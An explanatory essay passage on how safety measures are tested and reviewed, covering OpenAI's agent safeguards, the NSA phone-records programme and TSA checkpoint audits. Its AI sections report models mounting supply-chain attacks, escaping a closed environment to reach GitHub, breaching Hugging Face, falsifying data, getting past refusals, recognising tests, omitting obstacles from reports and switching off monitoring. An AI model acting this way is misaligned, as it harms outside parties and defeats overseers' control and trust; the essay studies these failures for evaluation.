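| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | 57% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | 12% |

About 150 runs with the policy and 150 without would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one on GPT-5.6 Sol. Detecting an effect as small as the one on Astra equally reliably would take about 30,000 runs of each kind, so Astra's result could be due to chance unless OpenAI ran a very large number of tests. OpenAI trained Astra to follow such a policy, which is a reason to test it on scenarios that its trainers never saw.

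Running a few test scenarios thousands of times does not make up for a lack of variety among them. Suppose testers write ten scenarios, run each one 2,000 times, and find that a safeguard works perfectly in five and not at all in the others. They know almost exactly how it performs in those ten, but if the ten are a random sample of the situations that agents meet, the safeguard could work in 19% to 81% of all such situations.

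### When the next model behaves differently

The confirmation policy looked like a much stronger safeguard when tested on GPT-5.6 Sol than on Astra. It cut Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, but Astra's rate was only 6.8% without the policy, so there was little to prevent. It also reduced Sol's rate of data leaks from 14.1% to 8.8%, but made no real difference to Astra's, which was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it.

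In that case the newer model was safer, but newer models did worse in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI gave agents a hard hacking challenge in a simulation that seemed to have left the internet reachable by accident. It recorded whether they went outside the challenge and attacked open-source software projects, for example by submitting malicious code under a false identity. This is called a supply-chain attack, because every program that relies on the project can pass the malicious code on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. OpenAI's system card, published three and a half weeks before AISI's result, gives a lower figure for an AISI test of this kind: 60 of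 499 runs, or 12%. The test or the version of the model may have changed in between.

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of these attacks, whichever model carries them out. At AISI's rates, it would miss about 6 attacks in 1,000 runs with Sol and about 29 with Astra. A company that tested the monitor on GPT-5.5 would have learned nothing about how well it works, because there would have been no attacks with or without it.

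AISI switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking by OpenAI's models, so its figures show how often the models did something the classifiers are meant to block, but not how often the classifiers would have blocked it.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models, Sol and GPT-5.5, never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval. If a person had answered those requests and refused, some of Astra's attacks might not have happened, but a test of that safeguard on Sol would have shown no effect.

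Clear instructions are also a safeguard, and they take little effort to write. According to the system card, attacks fell from 60 in 499 runs to 2 in 500 when AISI's instructions said more explicitly that the internet was out of bounds. The 95% upper bound on the remaining rate is about 1.4%. Even at the observed rate of 0.4%, about five of 1,200 agents, the number that took part in OpenAI's tests in July, would attack.

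A closed environment can also seem secure only because no model has tried hard enough to leave it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on one task for very long periods. OpenAI told it to post its results only on the company's chat system, but submissions to the public benchmark it was working on went to GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its closed environment, found one and made the submission. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked, so the environment would have seemed secure in a test with any of them.

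A developer therefore has to repeat the comparison for every new model. This is practical when the safeguard has a large effect, but the scenarios may also need rewriting, because a new model can do harm in ways that were not possible in the old scenarios.

### When the model recognises the test

A simulation is informative only if the model behaves in it as it would in real use. Models now often recognize that they are being tested, which makes simulations less reliable. For the system card, the evaluation company Apollo Research looked for signs of this test awareness in the models' written reasoning. It found them in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum setting, compared with 27.7% of GPT-5.5's samples at the high setting. OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning about grading, rewards and monitoring increased slightly during training, by an amount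 that depended on the training data.

Test awareness can make a useless safeguard look effective. Suppose an agent breaks the rules in 20% of runs when it does not recognise that it is being tested, and never when it does. Without a safeguard, it recognises the test in 10% of runs, so it breaks the rules in 18%. Testers then add a notice about the rules, which makes the scenario look more like a test. The agent now recognises the test in 60% of runs, and rule-breaking falls to 8%. The testers would conclude that the notice prevents more than half of all violations, although it might prevent none in ordinary work. They would make the same mistake about a training method that made the model better at recognising tests but did not change its behaviour in ordinary work.

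Running more tests does not correct for a model behaving differently when it recognises a test. In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Astra falsified nothing in another 20,000 runs whose instructions explained the harm false data would do. By the rule of three, its rate in those conditions is probably below 0.015%. Apollo still concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model, given its high test awareness and the three days Apollo had for testing. Apollo was right, because the rule of three accounts only for chance.

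Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra's reasoning in AISI's test often mentioned that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacked only when it had concluded that nobody could be hurt, the 29.2% overstates the danger. AISI considers this the main limitation of its result. The possibility is not very reassuring, however, because other developers' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they attacked outside systems.

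OpenAI has tried to make a test that looks more like real work. It took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, kept the record of each one up to the last step, and had both Astra and Sol carry out that step with simulated tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. If the two models were equally prone to it, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times. Astra showed signs of test awareness in 9.6% of its runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

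This is better evidence than a set of invented emergencies, but OpenAI could exclude test awareness only where it appeared in a model's written reasoning. The monitor also relied partly on that reasoning to detect misbehaviour, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Some of the fall in flags could therefore come from a change in what the model writes, not in what it does.

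Testing safeguards appears to be getting harder. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

### Tests built from past incidents

Testers can get realistic scenarios by copying real incidents. OpenAI did this in the summer of 2026, after the long-running model had taken several unwanted actions during internal use. It suspended access, turned the failures into tests, and found that improving a model's results on those tests also made it safer in use. OpenAI then repeated a small set of the original tasks with new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. It judged everything the safeguards missed to be of low severity.

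OpenAI described this work in a post on 20 July, nine days after other agents began breaking into Hugging Face. The breach came from hacking tests that OpenAI ran without its monitors, so the safeguards it had designed around the earlier failures could not have caught it. OpenAI warned in the same post that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

OpenAI then modeled another test on the breach. It took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, an academic set of hacking challenges in which an agent proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of text called a flag. It planted a second flag in the surrounding test system, where an agent could get it only by attacking something outside its task. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. In its launch announcement, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned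 model, citing figures of 48% for Sol and 0% for Astra from a test based on the incident. Six days after the release, it added a warning to the system card that a zero on such a narrow test is limited evidence about other tasks.

OpenAI says it did not train Astra on copies of this trap, although it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, so the result is some evidence that the training carried over to a new situation. But Astra did much worse than Sol on AISI's test, which also involved agents that attacked outside systems when they were stuck on a hard hacking challenge. AISI based its test on different incidents, in which agents had attacked real open-source projects. It had seen similar behaviour during its own testing, when agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. A developer who ran only the Hugging Face test would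 conclude that Astra was far safer than Sol, the opposite of what they would conclude from AISI's test alone.

OpenAI built two more tests after Astra's training had ended, so the training could not have been fitted to them. In one, where a second model had just refused to allow a risky command, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In the other, where the agent met a barrier such as an access-denied message, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. These were mostly low-stakes situations, but the 19% is more useful to engineers than the zeros because it shows what is left to fix.

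A test is no longer unseen once engineers change a model or safeguard in response to its results. Suppose they try 20 versions of a monitor on the same 100 incidents, and each version's true miss rate is 20%. By luck, the best version will miss about 12 or 13. If the engineers choose that version and report its score, they will seem to have cut the miss rate by more than a third. On new incidents it will miss about 20% again, another example of regression to the mean.

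Holding back incidents at random is not enough if many are nearly the same. If 30 of a company's 40 recorded incidents are escapes through the same kind of network fault, a random half will look much like the other half. Testers could hold back a whole kind of incident. For example, engineers would adjust the monitors using escapes, and the testers would then try the monitors on agents that deleted files or leaked data. This would better measure how a safeguard handles something new, although the testers could still test only kinds of failure that somebody had noticed. AISI values past incidents as a source of tests, but calls the search for failures that no earlier model has shown an "urgent and open technical question".

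### Safety cases

Developers need a way to combine these partial results into a judgement. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and note that safety-critical industries have long used them. A safety case for training an agent might claim that the agent will not break into outside systems. The claim would rest on evidence that the agent rarely tries, that its closed environment usually contains it, and that monitors catch most escapes.

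If an agent tries to escape in one run in 100, the environment fails to stop one attempt in 100, and the monitors miss one escape in ten, then one run in 100,000 ends in an undetected escape. This multiplication is valid only if the three events are independent. A more skilled model could well be better at both escaping and avoiding notice, so changing the model could make several of these figures wrong at once.

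OpenAI published guidelines on 29 September for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. According to The Indian Express, the company described safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The guidelines cover only training, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company.

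OpenAI has a good reason for caution. Nuclear engineers can rely on past tests of a pump because the pump stays much the same. AI safety cases sometimes rest on evidence that a model cannot do something, and that evidence can become outdated within months. In November 2024, AISI published a template for arguing that a system cannot carry out hacking attacks. It later spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A safety case that relied on this network being too difficult would have held for GPT-5.6 Sol but not for GPT-6 Astra.

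The guidelines also recommend that developers track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress. Such a threshold would stop a company from relying on a good score that a model achieved by recognising the test. But it would also give the company a reason to reduce the visible signs of test awareness, and a model could stop mentioning tests in its reasoning while still recognising them.

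### The withheld release of GPT-6.1 Astra

A safety test matters more when a bad result can stop a release. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, and tended to go beyond its permitted tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and reporting its work. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

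With this decision, OpenAI gave up a planned launch, so the tests were more than a formality. By contrast, airport checkpoints stayed open after covert testers got 67 of 70 weapons through. But nobody outside OpenAI used the model, so the harm it avoided can't be observed, like the harm any other successful measure prevents.

OpenAI could estimate part of the harm avoided by withholding GPT-6.1 Astra by running the model on the same recorded Codex tasks. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in about 0.063% of GPT-6 Astra's runs. If the rate for GPT-6.1 Astra were twice as high, releasing it would have led to about 630 more flagged runs per million. This would measure misbehaviour, not damage, and would apply only to tasks like those of OpenAI's employees. OpenAI would also have to compare GPT-6.1 Astra with the models people used instead, since they can still give work to other AI agents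 when one model is withheld.

A test before public release also cannot prevent harm that a model causes earlier. The Hugging Face breach happened during internal tests, and the September escape happened during training. The company has since added alignment tests that a model must pass before employees can use it widely as a coding agent. These tests come earlier, but still after much of the model's training.

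OpenAI later released a successor, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as the company's new frontier model. According to passages that thezvi quotes, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Inaccurate reporting was one reason OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model may still report much more accurately than the withheld one, in which case the tests led to a real improvement. Outsiders could judge this if OpenAI published all three models' results on the same held-back scenarios, along with the score a model needs for release.

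## Who judges the measures: agencies, companies and outside reviewers

OpenAI chooses which of its test results to publish, and the TSA chooses which figures to give about its checkpoints. Such an organisation can mislead the public even if all its staff are honest, because it decides what counts as success and holds the data outsiders would need to check its calculations. Suppose a safety programme has no effect, and its managers track five indicators that are each as likely to improve as to worsen in any year. If the indicators vary independently, there is a 97% chance that at least one improves, so honest managers looking for progress will nearly always have some to report.

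Fear of blame gives politicians a reason to keep spending on security and discourages officials from admitting that a measure does little. In June 2013 General Keith Alexander, then director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), told a House committee that he would much rather debate the agency's surveillance than explain a failure to prevent another 11 September (The World, 2013).

Outside reviewers do not carry that blame, but they know less than the staff and often see only what the organisation shows them.

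### How 54 foiled plots became one or two

Alexander was defending a programme that began soon after the attacks of 2001. The NSA collected records of nearly all calls handled by certain American phone companies, and from May 2006 it did so under court orders based on Section 215 of the Patriot Act. *Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014) describes how it worked. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. An analyst could search for a number only after a designated official found reasonable grounds to connect it with terrorism. The search returned the number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If every number had 100 contacts of its own, a single search could reach about a million numbers.

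The public learned of the programme on 5 June 2013 from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. Later that month Alexander said that intelligence from this programme and a second one had helped to stop more than 50 potential attacks. The second, under Section 702 of another law, collected the communications of foreigners abroad.

The claim grew as politicians repeated it. ProPublica's *Claim on Attacks Thwarted by NSA Spreads Despite Lack of Evidence* quotes Mike Rogers, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, telling the House that the programmes had "stopped and thwarted terrorist attacks" 54 times in the United States and Europe. WNYC Studios' *Not All Plots Not All Thwarted* plays a clip of another congressman, James Lankford, saying that all 54 plots were in the United States.

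Under questioning, officials gave much smaller numbers.

| Number | What it counted |
|---|---|
| 54 | Terrorism-related events anywhere in the world that either programme had helped the government to understand or disrupt |
| 13 | Those of the 54 with some link to the United States |
| 12 | Cases in which the phone records had contributed |
| 1 or 2 | Cases in which the government would not have stopped terrorist activity without the phone records |

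The NSA's deputy director, John Inglis, gave the figure of 12 at a Senate hearing in July, according to Associated Press (2013). Patrick Leahy, who chaired the hearing, had read the NSA's classified list of cases. He said the list was evidence for the foreign programme but did not show that the phone records had helped to stop even several plots, according to the transcript, Senate Judiciary Committee's *Strengthening Privacy Rights and National Security* (2014). When Leahy questioned him in October, Alexander agreed that the 54 were not all plots and that only 13 had an American link. emptywheel's *The Scandal of Lying about “Thwarted” “Plots” Started 4 Years Ago* quotes the exchange. Alexander also accepted that the phone records had been indispensable in only one case, or perhaps two.

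All four numbers may have been accurate. An NSA analyst who sends the FBI a phone number and later hears of an arrest will record a success, and may never learn that the FBI already had the number. The figure of 54 is therefore an output, a count of how often the agency supplied something relevant. Only the last row of the table is an attempt to estimate the difference the phone records made. The mistake was using the largest number to defend the phone programme. The Congressional Research Service's *NSA Surveillance Leaks* notes that the administration's arguments did not always distinguish between the two programmes, and Leahy thought the confusion was deliberate.

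### The oversight board's review

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which Medine chaired, examined the same cases with access to the secret evidence. Congress created the board on the advice of the commission that investigated the 11 September attacks. The president fills its five seats with the Senate's approval. The board had its full membership for the first time only days before the Snowden stories, and 13 senators soon asked it to investigate.

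The board's members received classified briefings from the NSA, the FBI, the CIA and the Justice Department. They read secret court opinions and inspectors' reports, and watched a demonstration of the phone database. Medine testified that the agencies cooperated fully. The board let the agencies check the facts in its draft passages on effectiveness, but did not show them its conclusions on that subject. Officials reviewed the report for secrets before publication, and their changes did not affect the analysis.

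In January 2014 the board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In one case in seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify a previously unknown suspect. The suspect had not been planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway. When the records were useful, they mostly added leads about people investigators already knew, or indicated that a foreign plot had no American connection.

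The board's unfavourable conclusion is stronger evidence than most claims about security measures, because the board looked at each case and asked what investigators would have known without the programme. The NSA also picked the cases and had every reason to choose its best examples, so the ones it left out were probably less impressive. A favourable conclusion would have been less convincing, because the omitted cases might have weakened it.

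The review still covered only seven years. By the rule of three, finding no decisive case in that time rules out only an average rate higher than about one every two years and four months. If the phone records were decisive once a decade on average, the board had about a 50% chance of finding no such case.

Rachel Brand, one of two board members who voted against ending the programme, argued that it was too narrow to ask whether it had stopped a plot lately, because it might prevent the next large attack. In the hearing published by the Senate Judiciary Committee as *The Report of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2015), she also valued the reassurance it could give. If officials learned of a plot abroad and could establish that nobody in the United States was involved, they might avoid a drastic step such as grounding every aircraft. She thought the programme intruded little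 on privacy, since the database held phone numbers without names and the NSA could search it only under strict rules.

According to Medine, the government had also hoped that a single database would let investigators trace a network faster and more completely. The board's majority replied that the government could still get particular phone records through other legal powers, and that the programme largely duplicated what the FBI was already collecting. If the programme saved time, there should have been a case in which the FBI would have been too late without it, and the board found none.

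The argument about reassurance depends on how complete the database was. Senator Richard Blumenthal mentioned reports that the NSA was collecting perhaps only 30% of calls, but Medine would not discuss them in public. If the reports were right, and the missing calls were no different from the rest, a search would have missed a plotter's single call to the United States 70% of the time. An official who kept aircraft flying because a search had found no American contact would have been taking a larger risk than they realised.

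Brand's point about a future attack is harder to answer, because the programme's past record cannot refute it. But the same point could be made for almost any measure, including many that the country cannot afford. The majority relied on a principle from the 11 September commission, that a government wanting to keep a power must show that it "actually materially enhances security". Under that principle, having little evidence that the programme had worked was a reason to close it, while Brand was willing to keep it for what it might do. The board voted three to two, along party lines, to recommend closing the programme. Most of its other recommendations were unanimous.

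### The successor programme and the board's later condition

Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. Under the programme that replaced it, phone companies kept the records and the NSA obtained those connected with court-approved numbers. The board reviewed this programme too, and *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report* (Setzer, 2020) summarises its findings for 2015 to 2019. The NSA wrote 15 intelligence reports that drew on the records, and only two gave the FBI information it did not already have. After one of the two, the FBI vetted a person and decided to take no further action. The other concerned a phone number that the authorities already knew about. The programme produced one significant investigation in all.

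Press reports at the time put the programme's cost at about $100 million, or $50 million for each report that gave the FBI new information. The public does not know what the investigation achieved, so it cannot judge whether that was a good price. The finding that two of 15 reports contained new information is far more useful than the figure of 54 plots, because it excludes what the FBI would have known anyway. The NSA stopped using the programme in 2019.

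The board lost most of its members in January 2025, when President Trump dismissed its three Democrats and left it without a quorum. An administration that can dismiss reviewers can prevent an unwelcome report without hiding evidence from them.

### The audit that the TSA's leaders could not read

The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security needs less help from the agencies he audits, because his testers can try to get past airport checkpoints themselves. They did so after the TSA began letting passengers keep their shoes on in July 2025. The department then controlled who could learn about the most serious result.

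On 18 September 2025 Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, limited access to a finding that the department had classified as top secret. CBS News lists the 13 people who could read it: seven in the department, three members of Congress, two in the inspector general's office and one in the White House. The list included no one from the TSA. Anyone else needed Noem's written permission. The restriction also prevented the inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, from discussing the substance of the audit with other members of Congress.

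Departments have a legitimate reason to keep such findings secret, because publishing a scanner's weakness would help attackers. But that does not explain why the TSA's leaders could not see the finding, since they already know how the scanners work and would have to carry out any repair.

Cuffari issued the final report on 1 November 2025. A department normally has 90 days to answer an audit with a "management decision", which states whether it agrees and what it will do. Cuffari's office wrote in December, February and March to ask for one. In February he told the TSA's leaders that he had been unable to discuss the substance with them since September. He also asked that the secretary lift the restriction, but she did not.

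Noem testified that the department had carried out all the recommendations, but Cuffari had received no evidence of this. Her claim could still be true, because the seven officials on the list could have ordered changes without telling the TSA why. But that would be a poor way to fix a checkpoint, and the department could have supported her claim by sending Cuffari the orders. Without such evidence, an auditor has only the agency's word that it fixed the problem.

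In late March 2026 the recommendations were still officially "open and unresolved", and Markwayne Mullin had just replaced Noem as secretary. Senator Gary Peters said his committee was examining possible obstruction of the inspector general's communications, according to Inquisitr's *Kristi Noem Faces Accusations of Ignoring TSA’s ‘Serious Vulnerabilities’ Warning* (2026), which relays earlier CBS News reporting.

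The same inspector general and agency handled another audit in 2026 without difficulty. ExecutiveGov's *TSA Tightens IT Access Controls After DHS OIG Audit* (2026) reports that auditors checked the computer accounts of 362 of the 6,179 people who had left the TSA in a year. They found that the agency often closed accounts late, even those of people it had fired. The TSA accepted all five recommendations and had already started a new procedure for closing accounts.

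That subject was less embarrassing for the department's leaders than a policy the secretary had announced herself. Outsiders can also use the published report to check later whether the TSA did what it promised, which matters because the agency was slow to carry out the recommendations it accepted after the 2017 audit of checkpoints.

### Six days at OpenAI

No inspector general can enter an AI company at will, so outsiders investigated OpenAI's July 2026 breach of Hugging Face at OpenAI's invitation. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit first spent two days at the company's offices. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones, an American magazine whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

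There was far too much material for three people to read in that time. If the three investigators had spent ten hours a day on site just reading the agents' 70,000 messages, they would have had about nine seconds for each. They therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, though they acknowledge in their report that such agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

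These limits make the investigators' report better evidence of what the attackers did than of what they did not do. If an AI agent points to a message in which the attackers shared a stolen password, a person can read the message and confirm it. A claim that the attackers never did something depends on the agent having searched everything well, which nobody can confirm by reading a few messages.

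In an overlapping review from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, also a non-profit, each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. According to Channel NewsAsia, they were always escorted, saw internal code on computers that never left the building, and spoke to some technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report and could remove sensitive information from the broad summary released to the public. The reviewers had agreed not to disclose independently what it removed.

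The reviewers had not verified the repairs that OpenAI said it had made, and they had assessed the monitoring as it stood on 21 July, before the company expanded it. Their work is good evidence that outsiders can find flaws that staff have missed, but it gives little information about how well the current monitors work.

Agreements that give outside reviewers access but let companies control what is disclosed were already common. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which non-public details METR could disclose. Companies would probably refuse access without this condition, but it leaves readers unable to tell whether a company withheld a detail to protect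 a trade secret or to avoid embarrassment.

### The embedded assessors

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company. On 16 November OpenAI named four organisations whose staff would work inside the company as assessors. It linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which it and five other companies had accepted independent assessments of their safety controls.

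| Assessor | What it will examine | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended | Six weeks from early December |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Not announced |
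| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, to find and correct faults | Not announced |

The terms differ, and Transluce has described its own in the most detail. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will see a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' unedited written reasoning and records of past training and tests. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from the report. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

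Transluce also negotiated some protections. It controls the wording of its report, and it will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If OpenAI refuses most requests, readers will know to discount a reassuring verdict. The complete version goes to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI, and Transluce can take disputes directly to that committee.

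Transluce's agreement also forbids it to publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because OpenAI blames an unreleased model for most of the July breach. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests work well on public models and badly on an internal one, it can tell the committee but not the public.

Most of the limits on Apollo concern whom it can interview and what evidence it can use. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI chooses which employees the assessors may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names, and it may withhold material because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It has agreed not to withhold data just because they are unfavourable. Apollo will publish two reports. According to passages quoted by thezvi, Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee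 only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR proposed in October. METR argued then that outside experts should ideally have access to code and computing systems comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions. A second METR assessment, covering the monitors, depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope.

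Goodfire is the least like an outside judge because it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve the models. It will publish some of what it learns. According to thezvi, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Its help may well make OpenAI's models safer, but its reports won't be an independent verdict.

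### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Several safety researchers objected that the programme fell short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow remits, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal chat system. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the July breach, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

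OpenAI had recently fired Korbak and two other safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during work with outsiders. All three say that the November terms make it easy for the company to hide what it wants. They have a grievance, but the published terms support their main claim. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

The objection about conversations and chat messages is the most important one. Before the July breach, OpenAI's staff had warnings that did not reach the people who could have understood them, which was a failure of people as well as of software. An assessor who studies only models and test results could miss that failure. The messages in which staff discussed the warnings would show who knew what, and when.

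Interviews with a few approved employees are a poor substitute. Suppose that five of a company's 1,000 researchers know about a problem. Assessors who interviewed 30 researchers at random would have about a 14% chance of speaking to any of the five, and the chance would be lower if the company steered them toward other employees. The assessors would be more likely to learn of the problem if the five could contact them. But under Apollo's terms, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them and is not on the approved list, so an employee who has just seen three colleagues dismissed may decide to say nothing.

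OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list and can request official confirmation of what they learn informally. The company also has secrets to protect from rivals and hackers. These are fair reasons to begin with a limited pilot, but they do not explain why Altman promised more two months earlier. thezvi also points out that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

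OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access. The first reports will be better evidence of the programme's value than the announcement, especially if they criticise OpenAI or list the requests it refused.

### Ratings of company safety frameworks

Other reviewers judge AI companies from outside by reading what they publish. Many of these companies have a safety framework, a document that names dangerous capabilities and describes what the company will do if a model acquires them. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. It found little evidence of how well these practices work in real conditions.

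The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, grades companies on their frameworks and other safety practices. In its July 2025 index, Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+. Companies cannot edit the institute's grades, so it is freer to criticise them than any embedded assessor. However, it has much less information, because it relies on public documents and a questionnaire that companies answer themselves.

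The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) shows the difficulty of judging outside tests from a company's own account of them. OpenAI said that the American and British AI safety institutes and three private laboratories had tested both early versions and final release candidates of its o3 model, and that it reported their findings "where possible and relevant". A rater can give credit for this answer but cannot tell from it which findings, if any, OpenAI left out.

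Grades of this kind measure the quality of a plan. A careful plan is better than none, and a low grade can embarrass a company into writing a better one. But OpenAI had monitors for misbehaving agents before July 2026, and they were not running in the tests where the breach happened. A rater could not have learned that from a description of the monitors.

### Access, independence, publication and power

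The reviews of the phone records, the airport checkpoints and OpenAI failed or succeeded at different points.

| | Oversight board, 2013–14 | Airport audit, 2025–26 | Embedded assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Secret documents, briefings and a demonstration | Testers ran their own covert tests | Models, records and staff that OpenAI approves |
| Independence | The president appoints and can dismiss members | The inspector general is part of the department but makes his own findings | OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and agrees the scope of each assessment |
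| Freedom to publish | Full public report after a check for secrets | The secretary controlled who could read the main finding | OpenAI can request redactions |
| Power to compel change | None | Can demand a reply, but the department gave none | None, though Transluce can appeal to a board committee |

The inspector general in the airport case had good access and the strongest evidence of the three, but could not show that evidence to the people who needed it. The oversight board had to rely on the agencies for its information, but it could publish its conclusion in plain words, and anyone in Congress could quote it. Freedom to publish appears to matter more than the quality of access, at least once a reviewer has enough access to reach a conclusion.

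Even so, it is unclear how much the board's report achieved. President Obama announced limits on the phone programme in the same month, after the board had sent the White House a near-final draft. Members of Congress had already introduced bills to restrict the programme, and in May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not authorise it. Congress might well have ended the programme without the report. Reviews are as hard to judge as security measures because no one can observe what would have happened without them.

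None of the three could order changes, but a court can. On 16 November 2026, the day OpenAI named its assessors, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asked one to do so. He argues that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance under state law, and he wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up the resulting profits. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he says in his complaint that the true extent of the violations is unknown because of the company's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the breach, and that every major AI laboratory faces the same problem.

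Both statements could be true, since a company can publish a great deal and still leave out what matters most. A lawsuit can reveal what was left out, because a court can order a company to hand over documents that no assessor's agreement covers. But lawsuits take years, and the attorney general is trying to win a case, so his selection of incidents deserves the same suspicion as the NSA's list of plots.

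The suit also shows that candour can help a company's opponents in court. Bonta's case relies partly on OpenAI's disclosure in October that its agents had suppressed alerts and switched off monitoring. He would have had less to cite if the company had not looked for such cases or had kept quiet about them. American aviation has partly addressed this problem since the 1970s by letting pilots report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate them. A pilot who does so can often avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. Similar protection would be inappropriate for a company that caused serious harm through recklessness, but it could make sense for minor incidents that the company found itself.

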